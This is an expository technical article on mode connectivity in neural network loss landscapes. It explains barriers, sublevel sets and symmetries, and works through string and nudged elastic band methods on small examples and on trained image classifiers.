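# Low-loss paths between minima in overparameterised neural networks

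## Loss, minima, barriers and paths

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function fits a set of examples, and the loss measures how badly it fits them (for instance, the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers). Training the same network twice from different random starting weights gives different final weights, but the two trained networks usually perform about equally well. Mode connectivity is the finding that a continuous path of low loss through the space of weights often joins two such solutions, or "modes". The path is usually curved. On the straight line between the same two solutions, the loss is typically high. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, measured a test error of 90% midway between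 two trained copies of a ten-class image classifier, which is what guessing would give.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) conjectured in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* that the solutions found by training are points on "a single connected manifold of low loss". In an older picture of training, each solution sits at the bottom of its own valley. Whether the conjecture holds, and for which networks, depends on how valleys, barriers and paths are defined.

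### Minima, saddle points and valleys

Let w denote the full list of a network's weights and L(w) the loss. Gradient descent repeats one small step, w ← w − η∇L(w), where the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest and η is the step size. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines the loss landscape as the graph of L over the space of all weights. This surface has one horizontal dimension for each weight and one vertical dimension for the loss.

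Gradient descent comes to rest only where the gradient is zero, at a critical point. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. A spurious minimum is a local minimum whose loss is higher than that of the global minimum, so training could in principle end there with a poor network. At a saddle point the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The index of a critical point is the number of independent downhill directions, or more exactly the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. A mountain pass, which drops away in front and behind and climbs on both sides, has index 1. (Some papers give the index as a fraction of all directions.)

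The sublevel set at a loss value c is the set of all weight settings whose loss is at most c. It may be a single connected piece or several separate ones. Any two points in the same piece can be joined by a path along which the loss never exceeds c. In *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) call a piece that contains no global minimum a spurious valley.

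Spurious minima and spurious valleys are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Every point in the interior of a flat shelf on a hillside is a local minimum, because no nearby point is lower. But a walk along the shelf reaches an edge where the ground drops, so the shelf is not a spurious valley. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) draws this distinction explicitly. A spurious valley can also contain no minimum, if the loss keeps falling forever along some route towards a limit above the global minimum.

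If every sublevel set is path-connected, the landscape has no strict spurious minima (spurious minima lower than every other point nearby). *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (Freeman and Bruna, 2016) gives the following argument. Suppose such a minimum has loss c. It and the global minimum both belong to the sublevel set at c, so a path inside that set joins them and never rises above c. But every other point close to a strict minimum has loss above c, so any path leaving it must rise above c, which is a contradiction. The converse is false, because a landscape with no spurious minima can still have disconnected sublevel sets, provided their separate components all reach the same minimum loss.

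### Barriers and the best path

The barrier on a path is the highest loss on the path minus the higher of the two endpoint losses. Any two solutions have infinitely many paths between them, and the interesting barrier is the one on the best path. Draxler and colleagues define that path by a min-max rule: for each path p from w₁ to w₂, take the maximum of L along p, then choose the p for which this maximum is smallest,

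p* = arg min over p of [ max over w on p of L(w) ].

In the flooding picture, the lakes around w₁ and w₂ merge when the rising water reaches the highest loss on the best path between them.

A related concept from chemistry is the minimum energy path, along which the loss gradient has no component perpendicular to the path. If it had one at some point, moving the path sideways there would lower the loss. At the path's highest interior point, the slope along the path is also zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the point is a critical point, normally a saddle. Two minima may be connected by several minimum energy paths, each with its own peak, and the lowest of these peaks is the lowest of any path between the minima.

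No search through a realistic network's weights can guarantee finding the lowest path between two minima. Any path a researcher finds sets an upper limit on the true barrier, so a flat path (one whose loss stays at or very near its endpoint value) is direct evidence of a connection, as long as the researcher has checked the loss densely enough between the computed points. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the minima are disconnected. Freeman and Bruna warn that two networks may still be connected when their algorithm does not converge.

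Studies of straight lines usually measure the barrier differently. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) subtract the mean of the two endpoint errors from the highest error on the line. They call two networks linearly mode connected when the result is about zero, in practice below 2%. *Manifold Metric* (2024) instead subtracts the interpolated endpoint losses, which at the point αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂ are αL(w₁) + (1 − α)L(w₂), the height of the chord between the endpoints. *Flat oceans* (2026) also measures the excess above the chord.

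These definitions all agree when the two endpoints have equal loss, but can differ considerably otherwise. If the loss rises linearly from 0.1 at one endpoint to 0.3 at the other, the barrier is 0 when measured above the higher endpoint or the chord, but 0.1 when measured above the mean endpoint loss. If the loss instead reaches 0.3 by the midpoint and stays there, the chord definition also gives 0.1, although the path never rises above its higher endpoint. It makes sense to reserve "barrier" for the height above the higher endpoint, because this height determines whether a path stays inside the sublevel set that already contains both solutions.

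### An illustration with one neuron and with two

A network small enough to work out by hand contains most of these ideas. Let it have one input x, one hidden unit (neuron) with no nonlinearity, and one output. The incoming weight is a and the outgoing weight is b, so the network computes abx. If the correct answer is always x itself, the loss, up to a constant factor, is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, which is a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Any continuous path from the solution (1, 1) to the solution (−1, −1) must pass through a = 0, where the loss is (0 − 1)² = 1 whatever b is, so every path has a barrier of at least 1. The straight line attains this minimum, because the loss at (s, s) is (s² − 1)², which peaks at 1 when s = 0. This peak, the origin, is a saddle of index 1. The loss falls from it along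 a = b and rises along a = −b.

For c < 1, the sublevel set has two disconnected components, but the landscape has no spurious valley because both components contain global minima.

Now add a second hidden unit. The incoming weights form a vector a = (a₁, a₂), the outgoing weights a vector b = (b₁, b₂), and the loss becomes (a·b − 1)². The old solutions survive with the new unit idle, as a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0). Consider the path

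a = b = (cos t, sin t), with t running from 0 to π.

The path starts at the first of these solutions and ends at the second. At every point on it, a·b = cos²t + sin²t = 1, so the loss is exactly zero. The first unit contributes cos²t of the output and the second contributes sin²t. Halfway along, at t = π/2, the second unit produces the whole output and the first unit's weights are both zero, so they can change sign without raising the loss. The extra neuron therefore removes the barrier of 1.

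The straight line between the same two solutions still passes through the origin, where the loss is 1. The pair is mode connected but not linearly mode connected, as is usual for large networks trained from different random starts.

### Why flat pictures of the landscape mislead

Most drawings of loss landscapes show the loss over a plane. In the two-neuron example, fixing the second unit's weights at zero and plotting the loss over a₁ and b₁ gives the same plot as the one-neuron network, with two valleys and a pass of height 1 between them. The two valleys are parts of one connected set in the full four-dimensional space, but the path that joins them leaves the plane immediately.

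The same thing happens at full scale. Garipov and colleagues plotted the loss of a 164-layer image classifier over the plane through three independently trained copies, and saw three isolated minima. They then plotted the loss over a different plane, through two of those copies and a bend point they had found by optimisation, and saw a curve of nearly constant loss connecting the two copies. Petersen and Zech note that random directions are very likely orthogonal to the route that training took, so planes in those directions also tend to miss the most relevant features.

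*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) reviews results on random functions drawn from a Gaussian model. With one variable, such a function has many minima and maxima and practically no saddles. As the number of variables grows, the ratio of saddle points to minima grows exponentially, because the surface must curve upwards in every direction at a minimum. If each direction were an independent coin toss, a critical point in 20 dimensions would be a minimum about once in a million times. The directions are not independent, so this figure is only a guide. One of the networks that Draxler and colleagues studied has about a million weights, so there are a great many directions in which a path might go round a wall that blocks the way in a drawing.

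High dimension alone does not guarantee a path around a barrier, however. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) studied linear networks in which every layer has the same width h as the input and output. For two layers and full-rank data, they proved that the zero-loss set has exactly two separate pieces for every h. The hyperbola is the case h = 1. At h = 1,000 the network has two million weights, and the zero-loss set still has two pieces. The theorem covers only exact minima, so the barrier between the pieces may be low. The task uses all h hidden neurons, so these networks have none to spare.

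### Symmetries, and two senses of "overparameterised"

Some changes to the weights, called symmetries, leave the network's output the same for every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue them in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, and two matter most for paths. An example network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and σ is a nonlinearity that acts on each hidden unit separately.

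- **Permutation symmetry.** Reordering the hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes nothing. In symbols, a permutation matrix P turns (W₁, W₂) into (PW₁, W₂P⁻¹).
- **Rescaling symmetry.** The common nonlinearity ReLU, max(0, z), satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for any positive α. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore changes nothing either.

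Permuting hidden neurons produces separate copies of a solution. Crisostomi (2026, *Model Merging*) gives their number as the product of the factorials of the layer widths, so a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons has about 13 trillion orderings. A loss barrier can separate these copies. In an example by Freeman and Bruna, a network with two ReLU units fits data from two clusters, and swapping the units gives a second, equally good solution. Every path between the two solutions passes through a point where the units' incoming weight vectors lie along one line. The loss there is at least 1/2, while at the solutions it can be arbitrarily small.

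Rescaling is continuous, so each solution of a ReLU network lies on a curve or surface of equal loss. In the one-neuron example, rescaling moves a solution along its branch of the hyperbola but never to the other branch. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists rescaling, permutation and redundant parameters among the reasons the weights that produce one function can form continuous sets rather than isolated points. Some flat directions around a trained network are therefore unsurprising. Draxler and colleagues set out to test a harder question, whether flat paths also join independently trained solutions that no such symmetry relates.

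When low-loss paths connect minima, the usual explanation is spare parameters, but "overparameterised" has two meanings in this literature. In most of deep learning, it means that a network has more parameters than the data require. For example, Petersen and Zech prove that, under mild conditions, a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) goes further and shows that every sublevel set is connected if the first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples.

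The other meaning of "overparameterised" is used in the teacher–student setting, a test bed in which a student network with K hidden units is trained to reproduce the output of a fixed teacher network with M. The student is well-specified when K = M and overparameterised when K > M, so a student with seven units is overparameterised by one if its teacher has six. Theorists often average the loss over all possible inputs in this setting. The supply of data is then effectively unlimited, so theorems that require as many neurons as examples do not apply.

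### Where the question came from

The interest in paths grew out of doubts about bad local minima. Because the loss of a neural network is not convex, researchers feared that gradient descent would get stuck in a minimum far worse than the best one, but in practice this rarely seemed to happen. Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddle points were the real obstacle. They located critical points of a small network trained on reduced versions of two image datasets, and found that those with high error also had a high index, as the Gaussian model predicts. This suggested that bad minima were rare but did not rule them out, and Safran and Shamir later found spurious minima in simple two-layer networks. In 2016 Freeman and Bruna asked instead whether sublevel sets are connected, and tested this by building a string of trained networks between two solutions. The same year, Ballard and colleagues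 searched for paths in a network with a single hidden layer. According to Draxler and colleagues, Ballard's group found high barriers with three hidden neurons and none after adding more. In 2018 Draxler's group and Garipov's independently found nearly flat paths between modern image classifiers. Draxler's group used a method that chemists had developed for molecules.

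## The string method, step by step

The string method searches for a low path by relaxing a whole curve at once. A chain of points, called images (or pivots in some papers), represents the curve. Each image moves downhill, and a respacing step keeps the images from bunching together at the ends. Weinan E, Weiqing Ren and Eric Vanden-Eijnden published the method in 2002, in *String Method for the Study of Rare Events*, and simplified it in 2007.

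E and colleagues were working on a problem from physics. A large molecule may keep one shape for a very long time and then switch abruptly to another, because the energy barrier between the shapes is much higher than the typical thermal energy. Almost all the computing time in a direct simulation would go to the wait before the switch. When the thermal noise is weak, the switch almost certainly follows a minimum energy path, so researchers can use that path to estimate the switching rate without simulating the wait. In one test, E and colleagues followed the central atom of a seven-atom cluster as it migrated to the edge. The smallest of their rates for the stages of this move was about 5 × 10⁻¹³ in natural units, and the rates came within about 1% of those computed directly from the minima and saddles.

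For a neural network, the weights replace the atoms' positions and the loss replaces the energy. The quantity of interest is the highest loss on the path, rather than the rates.

### The algorithm

Let w₀ and w_N be the two trained solutions, so that the string has N + 1 images and N segments.

1. Fix w₀ and w_N, and place the images w₁, …, w_{N−1} between them, usually at equal distances along the straight line.
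2. Move each interior image by gradient descent, w_i ← w_i − η∇L(w_i).
3. Measure the length of the string up to each image: s₀ = 0 and s_i = s_{i−1} + ‖w_i − w_{i−1}‖.
4. Draw a curve through the images, made of straight segments or smooth cubic pieces, and put the new images on it at equal intervals of length.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the perpendicular part of the gradient, ∇L(w_i) − (∇L(w_i)·τ_i)τ_i, is close to zero at every image. Here τ_i is the unit vector along the string at image i.

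Without steps 3 and 4, gradient descent would carry most images down into the two minima, leaving few or none near the pass, where the path is highest. Respacing the images along the curve is harmless because only sideways motion changes the curve. On a converged string with a real barrier, the images still slide a little in step 2, and step 4 puts them back.

The endpoints do not have to be exact minima at the start. If they can move in step 2, each one descends to the minimum of the basin it starts in. Studies of trained networks usually have both endpoints already and hold them fixed.

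### Projected and full gradients

The 2002 version moves each image using only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the string. The version above uses the full gradient and comes from *Simplified and improved string method for computing the minimum energy paths* (E, Ren and Vanden-Eijnden, 2007). Both versions have the same target path because they differ only in how images move along the string, and respacing cancels that motion.

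The projection needs the direction τ_i, which is hard to estimate from a few images. To keep the computation stable, the original method uses a different formula on each side of a peak, so that τ_i always points towards the neighbour with higher energy. With this estimate, the error in the final path shrinks only as 1/N, and the step size is limited to a constant divided by N, so a finer string needs smaller steps. The simplified method has no such limit on step size and, with cubic interpolation, its error shrinks as 1/N⁴.

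E and colleagues demonstrated both rates on the potential

V(x, y) = (1 − x² − y²)² + y²/(x² + y²),

with strings of 4 to 512 images. The first term happens to equal the loss of the two-neuron network from the previous section when its incoming and outgoing weights are both (x, y). The second term raises the top and bottom of the unit circle to height 1, so the two minima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have a real barrier between them, and the two halves of the circle are the minimum energy paths.

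The simplified method does worse with few images. Sheppard, Terrell and Henkelman (2008), in *Optimization methods for finding minimum energy paths*, compared it with the elastic band, a related method that spaces the images with springs. On a two-dimensional test surface, the simplified string followed the true path more closely with more than 25 images. With 10 to 25 it converged to a path that oscillated around the true one, and with fewer than 10 it never converged. The original string and the elastic band needed about the same amount of work and gave nearly the same path.

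### A run on the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network, with loss (a·b − 1)², a semicircle of zero loss joins the solutions a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (−1, 0). Suppose a researcher who does not know this starts a string of five images on the straight line between them. Each image has a = b = (x, 0), with x = 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Their losses are 0, 0.5625, 1, 0.5625 and 0.

The gradient at such an image is 2(x² − 1)·(x, 0; x, 0), which points along the line, so its perpendicular part is zero everywhere on the string. The string therefore already satisfies the stopping rule. With the projected gradient, no image moves. With the full gradient and a step size of 0.1, the image at 0.5 moves to 0.575 and the respacing step returns it to 0.5. Either way, the run ends where it began, with a barrier of 1, although the true barrier is zero.

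The middle image is at the origin. The Hessian there has eigenvalues −2, −2, 2 and 2, so the origin is a saddle of index 2. One downhill direction runs along the string towards the two solutions. The other leads off the string by changing the weights of the second unit, but the gradient is zero at the saddle, so an image placed exactly there does not move in that direction.

We now set both weights of the second unit to 0.01 at the three interior images. The middle image becomes (0, h; 0, h), where h starts at 0.01, and each step of gradient descent multiplies h by 1 + 0.2(1 − h²). By symmetry, the respacing leaves this image in place.

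| Steps | Weights of the second unit, h | Loss at the middle image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.753 |
| 25 | 0.723 | 0.227 |
| 30 | 0.957 | 0.007 |

For the first ten steps little seems to happen, because h starts small and grows by only about 20% per step. The middle image then falls quickly off the saddle. The other interior images follow, and the string relaxes to five points on the semicircle, 45° apart, each with zero loss. The images stop there because the whole gradient is zero. This is why five images are enough in this example, despite the instability that Sheppard and colleagues found on a path with a real barrier.

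If the push sets the second unit's two weights to 0.01 and −0.01, the middle image moves in a direction that raises the loss, and gradient descent returns it to the origin. But a random push almost always has some component in a direction that lowers the loss.

Zero loss at all five images does not mean zero loss along the string. The straight segment between two neighbours cuts inside the circle, and at its midpoint the loss is

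sin⁴(π/2N).

The bump is about 0.021 for five images (N = 4), 0.0014 for nine and 0.00009 for seventeen, so halving the spacing cuts it roughly sixteenfold. The loss is constant along the semicircle itself, but the string consists only of its images and whatever curve the researcher draws through them.

### Upper bounds and failed searches

A computed path gives only an upper bound on the true barrier, so a high path is weak evidence that the true barrier is high. The straight string in the example had converged perfectly, yet its estimate was too high by the full height of the barrier.

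Checking the index of the peak would have exposed the mistake. Van Koten and Luskin (2018), in *Stability and convergence of the string method for computing minimum energy paths*, point out that the highest point on a best path has index 1, as long as the Hessian there is continuous and has no zero eigenvalues. A peak of index 2 therefore means a lower path exists. In the one-neuron network, the peak has index 1 and the barrier is real. In a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so restarting the search with a small random push is usually easier than examining the full Hessian.

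Saddles of index 2 or more can also prevent the string from converging to a minimum energy path. *The String Method as a Dynamical System* (2011) studies an idealised string, a continuous curve whose points all slide downhill. The curve converges to a minimum energy path if these paths are isolated from one another. But a path through a higher-index saddle may belong to a family of paths that deform continuously into one another, and then the curve may spread out to fill a two-dimensional region or wander without settling.

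Van Koten and Luskin gave the first convergence proof for a practical version of the algorithm. They assume that the path alternates between isolated minima and saddles of index 1, and that the string starts close to it. The theorem doesn't cover flat paths between networks, because every point on a path of constant minimum loss is a minimum with other minima right beside it. They also assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives, which the losses of ReLU networks generally lack. The evidence that a path between networks is flat therefore comes from the losses measured along it.

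Even where the theory applies, there may be several minimum energy paths between two minima, and one run finds at most one of them. In 2002 E and colleagues used the string method to study how a thin magnetic film reverses its magnetisation. They found one path on which the boundary between magnetic regions sweeps across the film and another on which a vortex enters and crosses it. The first is more favourable in thinner films and the second in thicker ones. Draxler and colleagues warn that searches between trained networks can likewise get stuck on a path whose peak loss is far too high.

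Upper bounds on the loss along paths can be combined. If the loss never exceeds 0.3 on a path from A to B, and never exceeds 0.2 on a path from B to C, then joining them gives a path from A to C on which the loss never exceeds 0.3. A detour through B can therefore connect A and C with low loss even if a direct search between them fails.

Checking the loss at too few points can make the barrier look too low, because the highest loss may lie between the points checked. This is the opposite of the error caused by a bad search, which makes the barrier look too high. If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance and the checks are δ apart, the loss between two neighbouring checks can exceed the higher of the two measurements by at most Gδ/2. Nobody has a useful value of G for real networks. Draxler and colleagues say they cannot bound the steepness of the loss, so they instead measured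 the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring images.

Dai and Soljačić (2026) followed the same practice in *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima*, where they joined two networks that represent the quantum state of six electrons. The loss is an energy, measured in hartrees. It rises by 1.86 hartrees along the straight line between the networks, but by only 0.00072 along the path they found with an elastic-band search. Three out of every four points on their final plot were not used in the search and were included only to reveal bumps between the images.

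### The choice of distance

Both "perpendicular" and "equally spaced" depend on how we measure distance between weight settings. The default is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between weights. It can be a poor guide to how much a network's behaviour changes. In the one-neuron network, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function but lie 99 units apart. A string with equal spacing could have most of its images on such a stretch and few where the function changes.

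Changing the distance changes the minimum energy path but not the height of the best path's peak, since the min-max rule that defines this height involves only losses. The distance also affects how easily a search finds a good path and how well the images cover it. Dai and Soljačić use two distances. Their downhill steps follow the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probability distribution that the network represents. They space the images using the ordinary distance between weights.

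The images need not be equally spaced. The 2007 method lets the researcher weight each stretch of the string by its energy, which puts more images near the peak. *AutoNEB*, an elastic-band program used on networks, adds images wherever the loss on a segment exceeds a threshold. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the resulting images are unevenly spaced, so a plot of loss against image number does not show distance along the path. Such a plot can make long flat stretches look short and narrow bumps look wide.

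### Images, cost and stopping

Chemists often use few images. FACCTs' *Nudged Elastic Band Method*, a guide to chemistry software, gives a rule of thumb of 7 to 12 intermediate images, or 5 to 10 for each energy maximum. If only the height of the peak matters, the 2007 paper describes a method that takes less computation than a finer string. After a rough search, only the highest image keeps moving, with the gradient reversed along the string so that the image climbs to the saddle. On a standard test surface, a rough search with ten images took 70 steps and the climb took another 188, bringing the gradient below 10⁻¹².

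That approach suits a path with one clear pass. On a nearly flat path, it takes many checks to tell whether there is any bump at all. Van Koten and Luskin add images by setting a maximum spacing h. Whenever the string grows too long for its current images to satisfy that limit, they change the number of segments to the length divided by h, rounded up. In the worked example, the length grows by a factor of π/2 in the limit of many images, as the straight line becomes a semicircle.

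Each step requires one gradient for each interior image, and a string of 100 images requires storing 100 copies of the network. Respacing the images takes little computation, and separate processors can compute the gradients in parallel. Draxler and colleagues, whose elastic-band program respaced the images directly instead of using springs, estimated that one search takes roughly as much computation as training the network once.

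Respacing can also require a lot of computation because of how the energy is estimated. Dai and Soljačić estimate the energy at each image from random samples of electron positions, which their program updates gradually as the image moves. If they shifted the images along the string, they would have to refresh every set of samples at every step, so they insert new images without redistributing the old ones.

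Plain gradient descent moves the images slowly. In elastic band tests on a cluster of atoms diffusing over a platinum surface, Sheppard and colleagues needed an average of 412 gradient evaluations per image with steepest descent, but only 49 with a method that also estimated the curvature of the surface. The original string needed about as many. Such optimisers work poorly with the simplified string, because the full gradient it uses stays nonzero on a converged path with a barrier. Samanta and E therefore returned to the 2002 formulation in *Optimization-Based String Method for Finding Minimum Energy Path*. They minimise the energy at each image within the plane perpendicular to the string, where faster optimisers work.

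A string does not minimise any single quantity, so a researcher cannot decide when to stop by waiting for one number to level off. In 2002 E and colleagues tracked the largest perpendicular gradient on the string. The 2007 version stops when the images barely move over a full cycle of descent and respacing. Both rules can fail near a saddle of index 2. After the small push in the worked example, the perpendicular gradient at the middle image is only about 0.03. It rises to 1.1 as the image moves away from the saddle, then shrinks towards zero. A gradient tolerance of 0.05 would have ended the run before its first step, again with a barrier of 1.

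The gradient estimated from random batches never settles at zero, so Draxler and colleagues used a fixed schedule of steps with a falling step size instead of a convergence test.

Other versions of the method address problems that only partly apply to networks. NYU's *The string method page* lists a finite-temperature string, which samples a tube of likely transitions instead of a single curve. It also lists a string in "collective variables", a few quantities that summarise the full state of a system. Running the string in a reduced space like this has also proved useful for networks.

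### A string from student to teacher

Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, applied the string method to a network simple enough for theory to predict the result. Each hidden unit squares its input, and the student's output is the average over its m units,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j (w_j·x)² = xᵀAx, where A = (1/m) Σ_j w_j w_jᵀ.

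The teacher has the same form, with m* units and its own matrix A*. For inputs with d components, the student's function depends only on the d × d matrix A. The student has at least d hidden units, so A can be any symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. The training loss is a convex quadratic function of A, and its minimum is zero because A* fits every example.

Whether other matrices also fit depends on the number of training examples, n. Take d = 2 and a teacher that computes x₁², and train on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The correct answer is 1 in both cases. Every student of the form

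f(x) = (1 − t)x₁² + t x₂², with t between 0 and 1,

also gives 1 on both inputs, so its training loss is zero. On new inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, its mean squared error is 4t². The path from t = 1 to t = 0 is completely flat on the training data, while the error on new data falls from 4 to 0. Adding the input (1, 0) as a third example leaves t = 0 as the only solution.

For general sizes, with m* less than d, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues give the number of examples needed to single out the teacher as

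n_c = d(m* + 1) − m*(m* + 1)/2.

For a one-unit teacher this is 2d − 1, which is 3 in the example above. They proved a version of the one-unit result for large d. With fewer than two examples per input component, other solutions almost certainly exist, and with more than two there is a positive probability that the teacher is the only solution. The formula for larger teachers comes from counting constraints, and their simulations of gradient descent agree with it. When d = 8, a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 = 36 independent entries, but 15 examples are enough for a one-unit teacher because excluding matrices with negative eigenvalues rules out most of the alternatives.

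Their string ran through the space of matrices from the student's random starting point to the teacher, with 100 images equally spaced in the Frobenius norm (Euclidean distance applied to the entries of a matrix). The images moved as A does when gradient descent acts on the underlying weights. The student's end was not a minimum, so the converged string begins with the path that ordinary training would follow. If this path reaches zero training loss before it reaches the teacher, the string continues across a flat region of equally good solutions to A*. Gradient descent can only approach the edge of this region, but the string can cross it because its other end is already at the teacher. The method can therefore probe a landscape only when the teacher is known.

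The experiments used a one-unit teacher, inputs with 4, 6 or 8 components, and 8, 12, 16 or 20 training examples, with results averaged over ten runs. The thresholds for the three input sizes are 7, 11 and 15 examples, so 8 examples are enough only for the smallest input, 12 for the two smaller inputs, and 16 for all three. The strings matched this prediction. Below the threshold, the training loss reached zero while the error on new data was still substantial. Above it, the string reached zero training loss only at the teacher, and the training loss and the error on new data followed each other closely.

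The paper calls the extra solutions "spurious minima", but their training loss is zero, so they are global minima that generalise badly. The flat portion of the path was expected because the loss is convex in A, so the straight line between any two zero-loss matrices also has zero loss. The matrix square root turns this line into a continuous zero-loss path in the student's weights. Because the flat path was predictable, the study is a good test of the string method, but it is weak evidence about networks whose loss is not convex in any similar summary of the weights. For ReLU students, the corresponding reduced space consists of the overlaps between weight vectors that Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) use to describe spurious minima in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, and the string method can be used there too.

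More generally, whether flat paths exist depends on sample size as well as the number of spare neurons. With the same number of spare neurons, enough training data removes every flat path between students that compute different functions. The remaining flat directions come from a symmetry, since rotating the hidden units into one another leaves A, and therefore the student's function, unchanged.

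## Elastic-band searches between trained image classifiers

Like the string method, the nudged elastic band finds minimum energy paths, but it uses springs to keep the points along the path apart. Jónsson, Mills and Jacobsen introduced it in *Nudged elastic band method for finding minimum energy paths of transitions* (1998), and chemists still use it widely. In atomic simulations, a search commonly stops once the largest perpendicular force on any atom falls below a threshold, according to *Efficient Nudged Elastic Band Method using Neural Network Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (2025). Draxler and colleagues adapted the method in 2018 to connect modern image classifiers, and concluded that there were "essentially no barriers" between them.

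### Springs and nudging

The simplest elastic band uses gradient descent to minimise the total

E = Σ L(w_i) + (k/2) Σ ‖w_i − w_{i−1}‖²,

where the first sum runs over the interior images, the second over the segments, and k is the stiffness of the springs. If k is too small, the images slide away from the pass and leave a gap where the path is highest. If k is too large, the springs pull the band straight, so that it cuts corners and climbs over ground that the best path avoids.

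The one-neuron and two-neuron networks from earlier sections show both failures. In each, the straight line between the two solutions peaks at a loss of 1, but the true barrier is 1 in the one-neuron network and 0 in the two-neuron network. If the band has a single movable image, then for any k between 0 and 1, E is lowest in both networks when the loss at that image is k².

- In the one-neuron network, the image slides off the pass to a = b = √(1 − k), or to the mirror point on the other side. With k = 0.1 its loss is 0.01, and no image is left near the pass of height 1.
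- In the two-neuron network, an image that starts just above the middle of the line stops at a = b = (0, √(1 − k)), inside the circle of zero loss. With k = 0.5 its loss is 0.25, although a path of zero loss exists.

When k is at least 1, the image is at the origin in both networks. This gives the correct barrier for the one-neuron network but an error of 1 for the other, so no value of k works for both.

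Nudging solves this by discarding part of each force. The loss moves an image only at right angles to the path, and the springs move it only along the path:

F_i = −[∇L(w_i) − (∇L(w_i)·τ_i)τ_i] + k(‖w_{i+1} − w_i‖ − ‖w_i − w_{i−1}‖)τ_i,

where τ_i is again the unit vector along the path. In the example, take τ_i parallel to the line between the image's two neighbours. In the one-neuron network, the loss no longer drags the image off the pass, and the springs centre it there. In the two-neuron network, the springs no longer pull the image inwards, and it moves out to the circle. Any positive k now gives the right barrier in both cases.

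With many images, however, Henkelman and Jónsson (2000) showed in *Improved tangent estimate in the nudged elastic band method* that this choice of τ_i can cause kinks that stop the band from converging when the force along the path is large compared with the sideways restoring force. The remedy, as in the original string method, is to point τ_i towards the neighbour with higher energy. Henkelman Lab's *Climbing Image*, a guide to the method, compares each image to a weight hanging from its higher neighbour. The band hangs stably from the peak because each image's direction depends only on the image above it.

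The same guide warns that a band treats identical atoms as distinguishable, so atom 1 at the start must become atom 1 at the end. If the atoms are numbered differently, the search may find a different barrier between the same two physical states. A band between networks likewise turns neuron 1 of the first network into neuron 1 of the second, even if another neuron in the second network performs the corresponding function.

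Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked well across different loss surfaces and different numbers of images, so they set the spring force to zero and respaced the images before every step. They kept the perpendicular loss force and the improved tangent. The resulting procedure is essentially the 2002 string method, despite its name.

### Adding images where the path needs them

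Nobody knows in advance how many images a path between two networks requires. AutoNEB starts with a few and adds more between short optimisations of the band. Kolsbjerg, Groves and Hammer published the method in 2016, and the simulation package ASE includes it.

Draxler and colleagues compared the loss at the nine check points on each segment with a straight-line estimate from the losses at its two ends. They added an image where the loss exceeded this estimate by at least 20% of the range of losses on the path. Each segment gained at most one image per cycle, at the point of greatest excess. For example, suppose two neighbouring images have losses of 0.2 and 0.4, and the loss halfway between them is 0.5. The estimate there is 0.3, so the excess is 0.2. If the losses along the path range from 0.1 to 0.9, the excess is 25% of the range and the program inserts an image. As the path flattens,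 the range shrinks, so a smaller excess is enough to add an image.

Each pair of networks went through 14 cycles, or 16,000 gradient steps per image for those present from the start. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first six cycles, 0.01 for the next four and 0.001 for the last four. In a typical run on a 20-layer network, the band still cut one or two corners through regions of high loss after the first cycle. By the end of the fourth cycle the highest loss had fallen by a factor of five, and the seventh cycle, the first at a rate of 0.01, halved it again. After 14 cycles no major bumps in the loss remained between the images.

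### Replacing bad paths

A single search can still end on a poor path. Draxler and colleagues dealt with this by using the other networks as stepping stones. The peak of two joined paths is the higher of their two peaks, as the previous section noted. If L_AB and L_BC are the peak losses on known paths from A to B and from B to C, the lowest possible peak between A and C therefore satisfies

L*_AC ≤ max(L_AB, L_BC).

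This is the ultrametric inequality, which is stronger than the ordinary triangle inequality because the bound is the larger of the two numbers instead of their sum. The highest loss along a chain of paths is therefore the highest loss on any one of them, however many paths the chain has.

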